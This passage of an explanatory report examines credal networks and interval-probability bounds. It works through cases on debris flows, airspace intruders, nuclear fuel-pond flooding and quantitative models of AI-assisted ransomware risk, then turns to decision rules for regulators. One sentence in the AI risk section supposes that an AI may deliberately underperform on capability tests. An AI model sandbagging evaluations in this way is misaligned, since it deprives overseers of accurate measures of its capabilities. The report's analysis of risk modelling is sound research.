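| 2 | 0.084 to 0.087 | 0.263 to 0.273 | 0.639 to 0.652 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.275 | 0.642 |
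| 4 | 0.196 | 0.388 | 0.416 |
| 5 | 0.087 | 0.139 | 0.774 |
| 6 | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.982 |

The bounds separate the three classes in all six areas, and in five of them the upper and lower probabilities agree to three decimal places. Antonucci attributes this agreement to the strength of the observations and to the formulas. For these five areas, a precise network with values anywhere inside the input intervals would have given the same answers, so the analyst need not worry about those inputs. The classification of area 4 is still unclear despite narrow bounds, because the probabilities of medium and high hazard are almost equal, and better estimates of the inputs would not change that.

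Antonucci also used Area 6 to test the effect of a missing grain size measurement. Reports of the event ruled out two of the five grades of grain size but did not show which of the other three was present, so Antonucci allowed all three without weighting them. The probability of high hazard changed little, from 0.982 to a range of 0.949 to 0.988, even though grain size is very important in the physical theory.

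Antonucci then applied the network to the whole basin of the Acquarossa Creek, which has had eight recorded debris flows in 150 years. A laser survey divided its channels into 6,310 cells, each four metres across. Simple physical conditions excluded 305 of these, and the computer calculated exact bounds for the rest by running all of the roughly 500 Bayesian networks that the intervals allowed. The resulting map uses one colour for cells where the network predicts the lowest hazard and another for cells where it cannot exclude a higher hazard. Treating undecided cells as dangerous is cautious, but the map does not distinguish cells where a debris flow is likely from those where it is barely possible.

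The map places most of the danger on the main channel, which matches past events. Salvetti found all the results acceptable, but he had helped build the model. Debris flows had occurred in all six test areas, so the tests could not show whether the model gives false alarms. The formulas also rely on one theory of how debris flows start, and Antonucci mentions a rival explanation that the intervals do not cover.

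### Aircraft in restricted airspace

Switzerland restricts flights around events such as the World Economic Forum in Davos. If an aircraft enters without permission, the air force has to judge the pilot's intentions. *Credal networks for military identification problems* (Antonucci, Brühlmann and colleagues, 2007) proposed a credal network for this task, and Antonucci's thesis describes the network in detail. It distinguishes four kinds of intruder: a renegade who plans to use the aircraft as a weapon, a provocateur who wants to demonstrate, a pilot who has strayed in by mistake, and a pilot with a damaged aircraft.

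Nine further variables describe the intruder, including its height, speed, flight path and reaction to radio calls. Several sensors may observe the same variable, and the quality of each observation depends on how many sensors are in place and how well they work in the current weather. Swiss Air Force officers gave their judgements in words, which the researchers converted into probability intervals. For example, the probability that a good camera mistakes a light aircraft for a glider is between 0 and 0.1.

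The network treats disagreement between sensors differently from a Bayesian network. In a simplified example, two sensors each give a wrong reading with probability 0 to 0.1, and the statement they check has a prior probability of 0.5. If both sensors report that the statement is true, its probability is at least 0.988. If they disagree, its probability can be anywhere from 0 to 1, while a Bayesian network with an error rate of exactly 0.1 would return 0.5. Antonucci prefers the full interval because conflicting sensors leave the analyst ignorant, whereas 0.5 suggests that the analyst is indifferent between true and false.

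That answer depends on allowing an error rate of exactly zero. Either sensor could then be perfect, and the analyst does not know which one to believe. With error rates between 0.01 and 0.1, the same disagreement gives an interval of about 0.08 to 0.92, which is still very wide, but further readings could now narrow it.

In a simulated test, a provocateur flew a helicopter very low without sending an identification code. No interceptor aircraft were available, and there were patches of low cloud. The analysts gave all four intentions the same prior probability and used GL2U, the approximate algorithm for networks with loops, which ran in a few seconds. The upper probability of a renegade was zero. The results also ruled out a pilot's mistake, because its upper probability was below the lower probabilities of the other two explanations. The results left both a provocateur and a damaged aircraft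 as possible explanations.

In the first run, the bounds left two of the four explanations. When the researchers assumed better observations of the helicopter's height, the network correctly identified a provocateur. The first run had already settled the most urgent question by ruling out a renegade, the only one of the four that threatens the protected site. Its indecision was also useful because it showed which sensors needed improvement.

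An upper probability of zero calls for caution, though, because a mistaken zero could hide a real attack. GL2U does not guarantee its bounds, and an exact calculation can rule out an intention completely only if some table entries are zero. Antonucci reports that the network largely agreed with military experts, but acknowledges that its designers had adjusted it to match the experts' judgements in the scenarios considered. In *CREDO*, Antonucci, Huber and colleagues (2013) later presented a software tool that lets military experts build such networks from purely qualitative judgements.

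### Flooding at a nuclear power station

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the east coast of England, keeps its used fuel in a pond that needs electricity for cooling. If the fuel were no longer covered by water, its zirconium cladding could catch fire. *Robust vulnerability analysis of nuclear facilities subject to external hazards* (Tolo, Patelli and Beer, 2016) uses a network of 63 variables to trace how a flood could cause this. Deep water on the site could disable the emergency generators and the hydrants that refill the pond, and a flooded access road could keep fire engines away.

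The model, which its authors call an enhanced Bayesian network, has interval probabilities in some of its tables, so it works much like a credal network. The intervals for sea level and storm surges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of official climate projections. Other intervals reflect small doubts about the drains and sea defences, or ranges of failure rates in the engineering literature. Simulation and optimisation first convert continuous quantities, such as wave height, into probability intervals for yes-or-no events. A standard algorithm then carries these intervals through the network.

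The probability that the fuel becomes exposed is between 3.3 and 11.6 in a billion for 2010–2039, and between 9 and 297 in a billion for 2070–2099. Tolo and colleagues treat risks below about one in a million as negligible. Both intervals lie entirely below that level, so the risk counts as negligible even though the upper bound for 2070–2099 is 33 times the lower bound.

The bounds are less useful for judging whether climate change increases the risk. Both ends of the interval are higher in the later period, but the two intervals overlap, so the risk itself may not be higher. Much of this overlap may come from computing the bounds for each period separately. The station has the same drains and sea wall in both periods, so an analyst could hold those inputs equal and compute bounds on the difference in risk.

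For comparison, *Risk assessment spent nuclear fuel facilities considering climate change* (Tolo, 2016) modelled the same pond with 37 variables and exact probabilities.

| Event | Precise model, 2015 | Bounds, 2010–2039 | Precise model, 2099 | Bounds, 2070–2099 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood around the station | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0063 to 0.021 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0088 to 0.11 |
| Exposed fuel | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁹ to 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
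| Exposed fuel if cooling fails | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0062 to 0.021 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0087 to 0.11 |

The precise model's results lie far below the later model's intervals. For exposed fuel in the first period, even the lower bound is more than 12 million times the precise figure. The later model differs in structure and assumptions, and intervals around the old inputs alone would not have produced such a gap. One changed assumption seems especially important. In the precise model, the area around the station floods when the sea rises above 5 metres, while in the later model it floods when the sea passes local defences between 3.88 and 4.12 metres high.

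The table shows how much that assumption matters. In the later model, the probability of exposed fuel after a cooling failure is almost the same as the probability of a flood around the station. Site flooding is the main cause of cooling failure and also disables the on-site equipment, so the fuel's safety then depends on whether outside help can reach the station. The hydrants' failure probability has a very wide interval, from 0.0048 to 0.3, but this hardly affects the result because the flood that stops the cooling also disables the hydrants.

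The intervals for the site's own equipment look too narrow to cover everything that is unknown. The second model gives the drains a capacity of 281 to 309 millimetres of rain a day, but the modellers used 200 in the first model, which is well below that range. The lower bounds may also be too high, because the model ignores changes in the waves as they approach the shore. Tolo and colleagues expect this to make the model strongly conservative, which is safe for an upper bound but means the true risk could be below the lower bound.

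Tolo and colleagues gave human error less attention than the weather. They lacked the data to develop this part of the network, so they left it as it was in the precise model, although human operators are probably harder to predict than drainage systems. Morais, Estrada-Lugo and colleagues (2021), in *Robust data-driven human reliability analysis using credal networks*, note that safety measures that depend on people are considered less certain than technical ones, and use credal networks to model human error.

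No accident has tested the Sizewell model, and none is likely to at these probabilities. The argument of Ord and colleagues implies that the chance of a flaw in the model is much larger than an upper bound of 3 in 10 million. The bounds are more useful for finding weak points, such as the access road, than for measuring the total risk. Tolo and colleagues say the main target for further research is methods for tracing the uncertainty back to individual inputs.

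### Ships, road transport and banks

*Addressing the epistemic uncertainty in maritime accidents modelling using Bayesian network* compares precise and interval answers more closely. The probabilities in its model of ship collisions came from industry experts, who used verbal phrases with fixed intervals, much like those in Kent's scale. The researchers computed bounds with GL2U, then replaced the intervals with single values and ran an ordinary Bayesian network. All the precise answers fell within the bounds.

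This is a useful check on an approximate algorithm, but it does not show that the intervals were right, because exact bounds always contain such answers. The study also found that different experts' inputs led to different results, which is more informative about the risk. An interval from one expert may therefore leave out much of the disagreement in the field.

Other applications differ mainly in where their intervals come from. *Uncertainty analysis of accident causality model using Credal Network with IDM method* uses the imprecise Dirichlet model for road accidents involving hazardous materials. Rafiee (2024), in *A risk assessment of a gas pressure reduction station system*, combines a credal network with belief and plausibility curves.

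Banks face a similar shortage of data about operational risk, which covers losses from causes such as fraud, mistakes and failed computer systems. Antonucci, Piatti and Zaffalon (2007) proposed credal networks for measuring it and applied them to a real case. They argue that intervals represent the necessary expert knowledge more credibly than exact probabilities do. Mauá and Cozman point out that such assessments help to set a bank's capital requirement. This requirement is a single sum, so the bank or its regulator still has to choose a figure within the bounds.

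### Tests against known outcomes

The best evidence that an indecisive answer can be informative comes from *credal classifiers*, programs that sort objects into categories using sets of probabilities learned from data. When the data are too weak to support a single category, a credal classifier returns several. Researchers can check its answers against the correct ones over many cases, which they cannot do for rare disasters.

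Mauá and Cozman describe several tests of credal classifiers. Corani and colleagues used them to recognise textures in images. The classifiers gave no definite answer on degraded images, where standard classifiers usually did badly. Soullard and colleagues classified the movements of workers in an aluminium foundry, with little training data and very uneven numbers of examples per category. Their credal network chose a single category in more than 90% of cases, and they report higher accuracy in those cases than with a precise classifier. Some of that gain may come from leaving out the hardest cases, though identifying those cases is useful in itself.

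These tasks supply plenty of examples from the same process that later produces new cases. The debris-flow network, however, had only six test areas, and the military network was tuned to the experts who assessed it.

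## How current AI risk models treat uncertainty, and what bounds would change

Modellers of AI risk have even fewer past cases to test their models against than the debris-flow researchers had, and some use probability distributions instead of bounds. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has published a detailed set of such models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

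### From expert answers to distributions

Each SaferAI model calculates an expected loss in dollars per year by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The example published in the most detail is a ransomware attack. A gang of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its web software, steals its data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

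The modellers first estimate the loss without useful AI. Their most likely values are 10 gangs, 200 attempts per gang, a 6.4% chance that each attempt succeeds and about $0.8 million of damage per success, which multiply to about $102 million a year.

To estimate what AI adds, they link the inputs to two tests of hacking skill. Cybench contains 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws. An expert takes one of these tasks and supposes it is the hardest an AI system can reliably solve. The expert then gives the lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess for an input, such as the probability that a gang with this AI gets into the company's network. Finally, the expert states their confidence, between 50% and 100%, that the range contains the true value.

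Nine cybersecurity experts answered these questions for the ransomware model, discussed their answers and then revised them. This process takes weeks or months, so a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated five experts with different backgrounds for the other eight risk models. It also repeated the ransomware estimates for comparison with the human experts' answers.

A computer then fits a beta distribution to each expert's answers about a probability. For amounts without a natural upper limit, such as the damage, it fits a PERT distribution, which is a beta distribution stretched between a minimum a and a maximum b. If the most likely value is m, the mean is

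(a + 4m + b) / 6

Fitting a beta distribution can change an expert's estimates. For the step in which the gang runs its code on the victim's machines, the baseline estimate is 50%, with a 5th percentile of 20% and a 95th percentile of 90%. Every beta distribution with a single peak at 50% is symmetric, so if its 5th percentile is 20%, its 95th is 80%. The fitted curve therefore misses at least one of the expert's three numbers. An interval from 20% to 90% would keep both percentiles but lose the best guess.

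### From distributions to a yearly loss

The Bayesian network has a node for the AI's score on each test, with arrows to the inputs that the score informs. The steps of the attack come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics. The attack fails if any step fails, so experts only have to estimate the probability that a step succeeds assuming the earlier ones did. The attack's chance of success is the product of these probabilities. When a step has alternative methods, the model uses an OR gate if attackers can try all of them and a "choice" gate if using one rules out the others.

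For each sample, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every input from that expert's distributions, and calculates the loss. This keeps each expert's answers together, as the control node did for the two misuse experts earlier. But giving every expert the same weight is an extra assumption. A control node with a vacuous credal set would remove that assumption and give the lowest and highest average loss that any single expert's answers imply.

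The simulated experts' answers gave these results for the ransomware model after 100,000 samples:

| Quantity | AI available | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Best systems of October 2025 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.151 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | A system that solves the hardest test tasks | 0.013 | 0.044 | 0.176 |
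| Yearly loss | Best systems of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Yearly loss | A system that solves the hardest test tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

Multiplying the most likely value of each step can give a result far from the most likely value of the product. For the systems of October 2025, the most likely values of the nine uncertain steps multiply to 0.11, about seven times the 0.016 at which the sampled results peak. The sampled results peak lower because several steps have a long tail of low values, and one low value is enough to make the whole product small. For example, the most likely value for the chance of getting into the network is 0.66, but the 5th percentile is 0.18.

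With the AI of October 2025, the estimated loss rose above the baseline in seven of the nine models and fell in the other two, which cover espionage by a state and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues think the two falls came partly from the simulated experts, who judged that clumsy AI tools might hinder a skilled attacker but also gave much narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline did. Narrowing a lopsided range can lower its mean even if the best guess stays the same. A PERT distribution with a most likely value of 10 has a mean of 13.5 if its limits are 1 and 40, but a mean of 10 if they are 7 and 13, which looks like a fall in risk when only averages are compared. With bounds, the analyst would see that the new range lies inside the old one and gives no reason to think the risk has changed.

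The results also depend on the choice of experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human experts' estimates of how much AI multiplies the total loss were much higher, in some cases more than ten times as high. The sampled range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion comes from the simulated experts alone, so it does not include this disagreement.

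The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower estimate for an AI that could solve a harder task, even though they were told that it could also solve all the easier ones. An analyst using credal sets could rule this out with a monotonicity constraint, which requires that a more capable AI never make a gang less likely to succeed. That constraint would also rule out the "clumsy tool" effect, so the analyst would first have to decide whether the effect is real.

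### Correlations the models leave out

The network allows for dependence between the steps and lets several inputs depend on the same test score. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that other links are missing. They do not connect the number of attackers to the chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more attackers. They treat alternative routes to the same goal as independent unless they share a step. They also considered copulas, which make sampled values rise and fall together to a chosen degree, but left them out to keep the models simple.

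The network currently treats an AI's test score as a measured fact. If the testers fail to draw out everything the AI can do, or the AI deliberately does badly, every estimate that depends on the score is too low. Murray and colleagues regard this missing link as potentially more important than any input, and they expect that a node for it would dominate all the others.

In their September 2026 workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues report the same gap across the field. They found that most current models assume independent parameters and that this assumption is rarely justified, since an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. But modelling the correlations is laborious because their number grows with the square of the number of parameters. Five parameters form 10 pairs, while the 14 uncertain inputs in the ransomware model form 91. Modellers must also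 estimate each correlation, and the workshop paper warns that the added uncertainty can defeat the purpose of modelling them.

Bounds avoid the 91 estimates because they cover every combination of input values. The price is a much wider range.

### Data and opinion in the ransomware model

Some inputs rest on surveys and court records, while others rest on almost no data. The appendix to the cyber report presents the evidence for the baseline.

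| Input | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Share of attacks that begin with a software flaw | 25% to 29% in a survey of companies of about the right size |
| Cost of recovery | Survey averages of about $1.5 million one year and $638,000 the next |
| Share of victims who pay | About 30% according to two firms, 56% in a survey |
| Share of gangs that both steal and encrypt data | Related figures from 30% to 96%, which do not all measure the same thing |
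| Attempts per gang | Hardly any data on failed attempts; three indirect estimates of 150, 350 and 400 a year |
| Chance of success at each step | General statistics about company defences, and the modellers' judgement |
| Effect of AI on any input | Opinions of human or simulated experts |

Even a real statistic may not determine the probability it supports. Murray and colleagues tested one of their reviewers by falsifying three of twelve probabilities and rewriting the reasons to match. For the step in which the gang runs its code, the original estimate was 50% and the false one was 85%. Both versions cited the finding that 6% of one security firm's alerts concerned suspicious scripts, and both included the warning "source material is weak".

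The reviewer objected to all three false values and suggested 60% for this one, with a range of 40% to 80%. That is a good sign, although the modellers had warned him that some values might be false, and without that warning a reviewer might have checked less carefully. His range is much narrower than the modellers' range of 20% to 90%. An analyst who wants to include both opinions has to keep the wider range.

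The range for the number of gangs comes from a short chain of guesses. The modellers start with 700 affiliates, the groups or individuals who carry out attacks with ransomware that they rent from a larger operation. They then multiply by the shares that are gangs of the right size, attack companies of the right size, use both kinds of extortion and enter through software flaws. The most likely result is 10. For the 5th percentile they set three of these shares low together:

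700 × 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.32 ≈ 1

For the 95th percentile, the modellers set the same three shares high and get about 40. The bounds of a credal network are calculated the same way. If the three shares were independent and each low value were a 5th percentile, all three would be that low only about once in 8,000 times. So the modellers in effect compute bounds for this input, but call them percentiles and sample from them as percentiles.

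A more serious doubt concerns the number of attempts. Police and industry records suggest three to six successful attacks per affiliate per year. The cyber report treats an affiliate here as one person, multiplies by ten to get a figure for the whole gang, and divides by a success rate of about 10% to reach 350 attempts. Elsewhere it defines an affiliate as the whole gang. Under that definition, the same records imply only 30 to 60 attempts per gang, below the model's 5th percentile of 75. A range covering both definitions would have to start at about 30.

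Experts' stated ranges are an uncertain guide to how wide the intervals should be. Murray and colleagues checked whether nine experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation for each expert ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts were no less sure of themselves when they disagreed with the group. This tests modesty rather than accuracy, since the whole group could be wrong, but it suggests that analysts should not simply adopt each expert's range as a credal set.

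### The ransomware model with bounds

Murray and colleagues considered credal networks and Dempster-Shafer theory for their method. They agreed that these represent interval-valued beliefs cleanly, but chose Bayesian networks, noting that the alternatives can be computationally demanding. This is a fair objection to credal networks in general, as the section on computation showed, but it does not apply to the ransomware model, where raising any input raises the loss. Setting every input to its lowest value gives the lower bound, and setting every input to its highest gives the upper bound, so two multiplications are enough.

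The intervals below run from the published 5th to 95th percentile of each input for AI as of October 2025. The first three steps are the least certain.

| Input | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 3.7 | 57.8 | 16 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 71 | 588 | 8 |
| Getting into the network | 0.18 | 0.93 | 5 |
| Running code | 0.10 | 0.92 | 9 |
| Gaining administrator rights | 0.18 | 0.95 | 5 |
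| The other six uncertain steps together | 0.098 | 0.63 | 6 |
| Damage per successful attack | $0.30 million | $2.55 million | 8 |

The damage is the cost of recovery plus the ransom multiplied by the chance that the victim pays. The bounds are far wider than the sampled ranges:

| Quantity | Sampled range (5th to 95th percentile) | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.0044 to 0.15 | 0.0003 to 0.51 |
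| Yearly loss | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion | $25,000 to $45 billion |

The sampled range for the loss spans a factor of about 200, while the bounds span a factor of 1.8 million, for the same reason as in the earlier ten-step chain.

The bounds also show the range the model would give if all 14 inputs rose and fell together perfectly, with 5% of the sampled losses below $25,000 and 5% above $45 billion. The two columns therefore contain the same percentiles of the same model under different assumptions about dependence. The published range assumes almost no dependence beyond the choice of expert and the test scores, while the bounds correspond to complete dependence. The workshop's view that AI capabilities move together suggests that the true range is wider than the published one. But complete dependence is not believable either, because the damage from an attack and the number of gangs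 have little to do with each other.

These bounds are also not guaranteed to contain the truth. Each input has a 10% chance of lying outside its interval, according to the model's distributions. If the inputs were independent, the chance that all 14 lie inside would be 23%. An analyst building a credal network from the start would have to ask the experts for limits they are unwilling to go beyond, which would make the bounds wider still.

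### Using records to narrow the bounds

Taken literally, neither end of the range is realistic. At the lower bound, all the gangs together carry out one successful attack every 12 years, although the modellers chose this kind of attack because it is common. At the upper bound, 58 gangs carry out about 17,500 successful attacks a year and collect $12.5 billion in ransoms. Ransomware victims worldwide paid $813 million in 2024, according to figures from the analytics firm Chainalysis quoted in the cyber report.

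The analyst can use these records as constraints, as in the earlier example of an incident rate and a causal account of the same incidents. The number of attempts and the nine steps matter to the loss only through their product, the number of successful attacks per gang. The records put that number at three to six if an affiliate is a gang, and at 30 to 60 if it is one person. Allowing everything from 3 to 60 gives

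- a lower bound of 3.7 × 3 × $0.30 million, or about $3.4 million
- an upper bound of 57.8 × 60 × $2.55 million, or about $8.9 billion

The ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound falls from 1.8 million to about 2,600. Adding the $813 million limit on ransoms lowers the upper bound only slightly further, to $7.2 billion, because most of the damage is the cost of recovery, which this limit does not restrict.

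These constraints assume that the records still describe gangs that use the AI of October 2025, and that few victims kept quiet. The first assumption becomes harder to defend as AI improves, and for a future system that solves the hardest test tasks, it would assume away the effect the model is meant to estimate. For such a system, the analyst could keep the constraint on the baseline and ask the experts only by what factor AI multiplies the number of successful attacks. The uncertainty about today's gangs would then cancel when she compares the loss with AI to the loss without it. In the published model, experts see the baseline but answer with new absolute values, so the simulated experts' failure to reproduce the baseline's ranges can be mistaken for an effect of AI.

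Bounds also change which input seems most worth studying. Murray and colleagues found that all four factors contribute about equally to the uncertainty in the sampled loss. Without the constraints from the records, the chance of success widens the bounds by a factor of about 1,700, compared with 16 for the number of gangs and 8 each for the attempts and the damage. The first three steps alone contribute a factor of about 260 to the 1,700. Measuring how often attackers with AI get through these steps would therefore narrow the bounds most. The experiment would have to use realistic company networks, because the two hacking tests measure only whether an AI can solve a task.

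### More detail and false accuracy

The nine steps also illustrate a dispute about how detailed a risk model should be. Murray and colleagues see three advantages in small steps: experts can judge them more easily, they suit AI tests, which usually measure narrow skills, and they show where a defence would help most. But they warn that experts who judge small steps may each imagine a different attack, so the combined estimate matches no attack that could really happen. This is the same free-mixing problem as with the two misuse experts. Murray and colleagues therefore avoid splitting a step if there is data on its outcome but not on the routes to it.

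Workshop participants were more sceptical. Jackson and colleagues report doubts that the available data justify complex models, and a concern that extra detail gives "a false sense of accuracy" and makes the results very sensitive to poorly grounded assumptions. Some participants preferred to combine many weak sources into an estimate correct to within an order of magnitude.

The ransomware model supports the sceptics on this point, since replacing ten separate inputs with one recorded number made the bounds about 700 times narrower. Sampling can hide how much the extra inputs widen the bounds, because drawing each part of a step separately may even narrow the final range.

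### Scenarios left out

SaferAI's classification of attackers, targets and methods allows 560 combinations, but the cyber report models nine scenarios. According to Jackson and colleagues, workshop participants suggested that many current methods may therefore in effect produce lower bounds on the total risk. The models also leave out ways an attack could succeed within each scenario. An OR gate normally has a "leak" term for unlisted causes, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity.

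Even a correct estimate for nine scenarios is a lower bound in the workshop's sense, because it omits the harm from all the others. This differs from the lower probability of a credal network. A credal network's upper bound for one scenario also omits the harm from other scenarios. The $8.9 billion is an upper bound on the loss from one kind of ransomware attack and does not cover espionage or sabotage.

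The total for the nine scenarios is also not a guaranteed lower bound. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI and that defenders do not respond with better defences. Both assumptions push the estimates up. But the experts estimated averages and may have given too little weight to rare, enormous losses, which would push the estimates down. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling these losses separately. Without a judgement about how large these errors are, nobody can say whether the total is too high or too low.

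An analyst can include the missing scenarios in a credal network by adding a cause of harm called "anything else", with an interval for its probability. If she has no basis for an upper limit on that probability, the upper bound on the total risk is 1, however carefully she has modelled the rest. To get an upper bound below 1, she needs a defensible limit on what the model leaves out, as with the 5% chance of a wrong graph.

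### Several models instead of one

Workshop participants came close to agreeing that the field needs many models. Jackson and colleagues suggest running several with different assumptions and comparing the results. If the results are similar, confidence in them should increase, and if they differ, the comparison shows which assumptions matter. Two models may give very different losses but still rank three safety measures in the same order, which can be enough to decide which measure to fund.

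The workshop paper proposes averaging the models' results and points to Bayesian model averaging, which weather forecasters use. This method weights each model by how well it has predicted past outcomes. Forecasters can check their predictions every day, but catastrophic AI risks provide no outcomes from which to calculate the weights, so equal weights would be chosen without such evidence. The alternative is to treat the choice of model like the choice between two experts and report the range of results. For example, if three models gave yearly probabilities of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 for a disaster, the equal-weight average would be 0.037, most of it from the third model, while the range would be 0.001 to 0.1.

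Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they share sources. The human and simulated experts in the SaferAI study saw the same baseline, and the language model had learned from much of the same public writing on cybercrime that human experts read. The workshop paper also raises a concern about circularity, because the tools that produce the estimates belong to the class of systems whose risk they estimate.

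### A network for risk thresholds

Jackson and colleagues, in their January 2026 paper on cyber threats, start from the thresholds at which AI companies promise to take extra precautions. Most of these thresholds describe what an AI can do, in words such as "meaningful uplift" to a "low-skilled actor". The AI company Magic was more specific than most. One of its thresholds is crossed if a malicious actor as skilled as a talented computer science undergraduate, given three months and $1 million of computing power, has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. Magic gave exact figures for the time and money, but "substantial chance" is as vague as the "serious possibility" in the 1951 estimate on Yugoslavia.

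Their paper argues that thresholds should be quantitative and proposes using Bayesian networks to estimate whether an AI system has crossed one. Its example is AI-assisted phishing, for which it turns written findings into measurable variables. SaferAI models one attack from start to finish, while this approach models the wider system, with nodes for threats, safeguards and defences.

The workshop paper lists some limitations of the approach. A network without cycles cannot directly represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. Modellers can add a copy of each node for every month or year, but this multiplies the number of inputs. The probability tables can also grow exponentially as the network becomes more complex. A yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no parents has 1,024 rows, and in a field with few records, experts may be able to defend numbers for only a few dozen of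 them.

When a modeller can defend only some rows of a conditional probability table, a Bayesian network still needs exact probabilities for the others, so the modeller has to fill them with a formula or a guess. A credal network can use narrow intervals for the defensible rows and allow anything from 0 to 1 in the rest, or limit the rest with a judgement such as "an extra safeguard never makes an attack more likely to succeed". If the resulting bounds on the risk lie entirely below the threshold, the missing rows can't push the risk above it. If the bounds lie on both sides of the threshold, the side on which a Bayesian network's exact answer fell would have depended on how the modeller filled those rows.

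## Deciding when a risk is known only within bounds

If the bounds on a risk lie on both sides of a threshold, someone still has to decide whether to release the system. When probabilities are exact, the standard advice is to choose the option with the highest expected payoff, the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. A credal set gives each option a lowest and a highest expected payoff, and decision theorists disagree about how to compare the options.

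### Six rules and four options

Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares the main decision rules, assuming that the choice does not affect the uncertain event. This assumption fails for serious harm, H, because releasing a model makes harm more likely, but it holds for the dangerous capability, C, because the model being judged either has it or lacks it, whatever the regulator decides.

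Suppose a regulator can let a developer deploy a model, delay it for further work, restrict it to vetted customers, or let the developer publish the model's weights so that anyone can run it. The payoffs below are invented, are in millions of dollars, and include the average cost of any harm. Delay pays off if the model has the capability, because the developer uses the time to remove it. P(C) lies between 0.1 and 0.6, as before.

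| Option | Payoff if C is true | Payoff if C is false | Lowest expected payoff | Highest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | −40 | 60 | 0 | 50 |
| Delay | 50 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Restrict | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Publish weights | −135 | 65 | −55 | 45 |

Deployment has the highest expected payoff, $30 million, under the original estimate of 0.3 for P(C). When the interval replaces that estimate, the six rules give six different answers.

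| Rule | What it selects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case expectation | The option with the highest lowest expected payoff | Restrict |
| Best-case expectation | The option with the highest highest expected payoff | Deploy |
| Weighted mix | The option with the highest average of the two, with weight w on the lowest | Deploy if w is below 0.7, restrict if it is above |
| E-admissibility | Every option that is best for at least one distribution in the set | Deploy, delay |
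| Maximality | Every option that no other single option beats for all distributions in the set | Deploy, delay, restrict |
| Interval dominance | Every option whose highest expected payoff is at least as high as the lowest of every other option | All four |

Deployment is best if P(C) is below 0.4, and delay is best if it is higher. Restriction is never best, so E-admissibility excludes it, although the worst-case rule selects it. Maximality keeps restriction because it does better than delay when P(C) is 0.1 and better than deployment when P(C) is 0.6. Publishing the weights does worse than deployment at every P(C) from 0.1 to 0.6, so maximality excludes it. Interval dominance does not exclude it, because that rule compares the two options' ranges without requiring the same value of P(C) in both.

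Troffaes favours E-admissibility over maximality, partly because of an argument about lotteries. If the regulator deploys with probability 1/3 and delays with probability 2/3, the expected payoff is $20 million whatever P(C) is, which is better than the $15 million from restriction. That argument is less persuasive for a regulator, who could hardly defend deciding by lottery. The two rules always agree when there are only two options, such as approving or refusing.

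The weighted mix never selects delay, whatever the weight, because it uses only the two ends of each range. Levi's version of E-admissibility can select delay because, as Elga describes it, it applies further conditions that depend on the decision-maker's values. If one such condition favors the option with the best worst case, delay is chosen over deployment because its worst case is 5 and deployment's is 0.

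The last three rules in the table can return several options, and Williamson objects that this leads to paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that imprecise probabilities are partly meant to represent options that nobody can rank. A regulator still has to act, but a list of defensible options shows which choices the evidence leaves open and a judgement about values must settle. The list can also shrink as evidence arrives. If a study lowered the upper end of P(C) to 0.35, E-admissibility and maximality would both leave only deployment. The worst-case rule returns a single option even if P(C) is vacuous, so the answer alone does not show how little the regulator knows.

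*Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, from the BSPS, points out that exact and imprecise methods generally lead to the same behaviour in the long run, once further evidence of the same kind makes little difference. Regulators have to make decisions about catastrophic AI risks long before that point.

### A limit of 1 in 100

Many safety rules set a limit on risk instead of comparing payoffs. Suppose a regulator allows release only if the probability of serious harm is at most 0.01. In the four-variable network, the point estimate of 0.0074 is below this limit. The bounds of 0.000145 and 0.094 lie on either side of it, so they do not determine whether the rule allows release.

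The developer can release the model if the regulator applies the limit to the lower bound, but not if the regulator applies it to the upper bound. Applying the limit to the upper bound is a form of the worst-case rule. Suppose release brings a benefit of $100 million and serious harm would cost $10 billion, so that release breaks even at a risk of 0.01. The expected payoff of release ranges from a loss of $840 million to a gain of about $99 million, while refusal gives zero. The worst-case rule therefore selects refusal, while maximality keeps both options.

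Whether a rule limits the upper or the lower bound of the risk determines who has the burden of proof. If it limits the upper bound, the developer has to show that the risk is acceptable under every assumption consistent with the evidence. If it limits the lower bound, opponents of release have to show that the risk is unacceptable under every such assumption.

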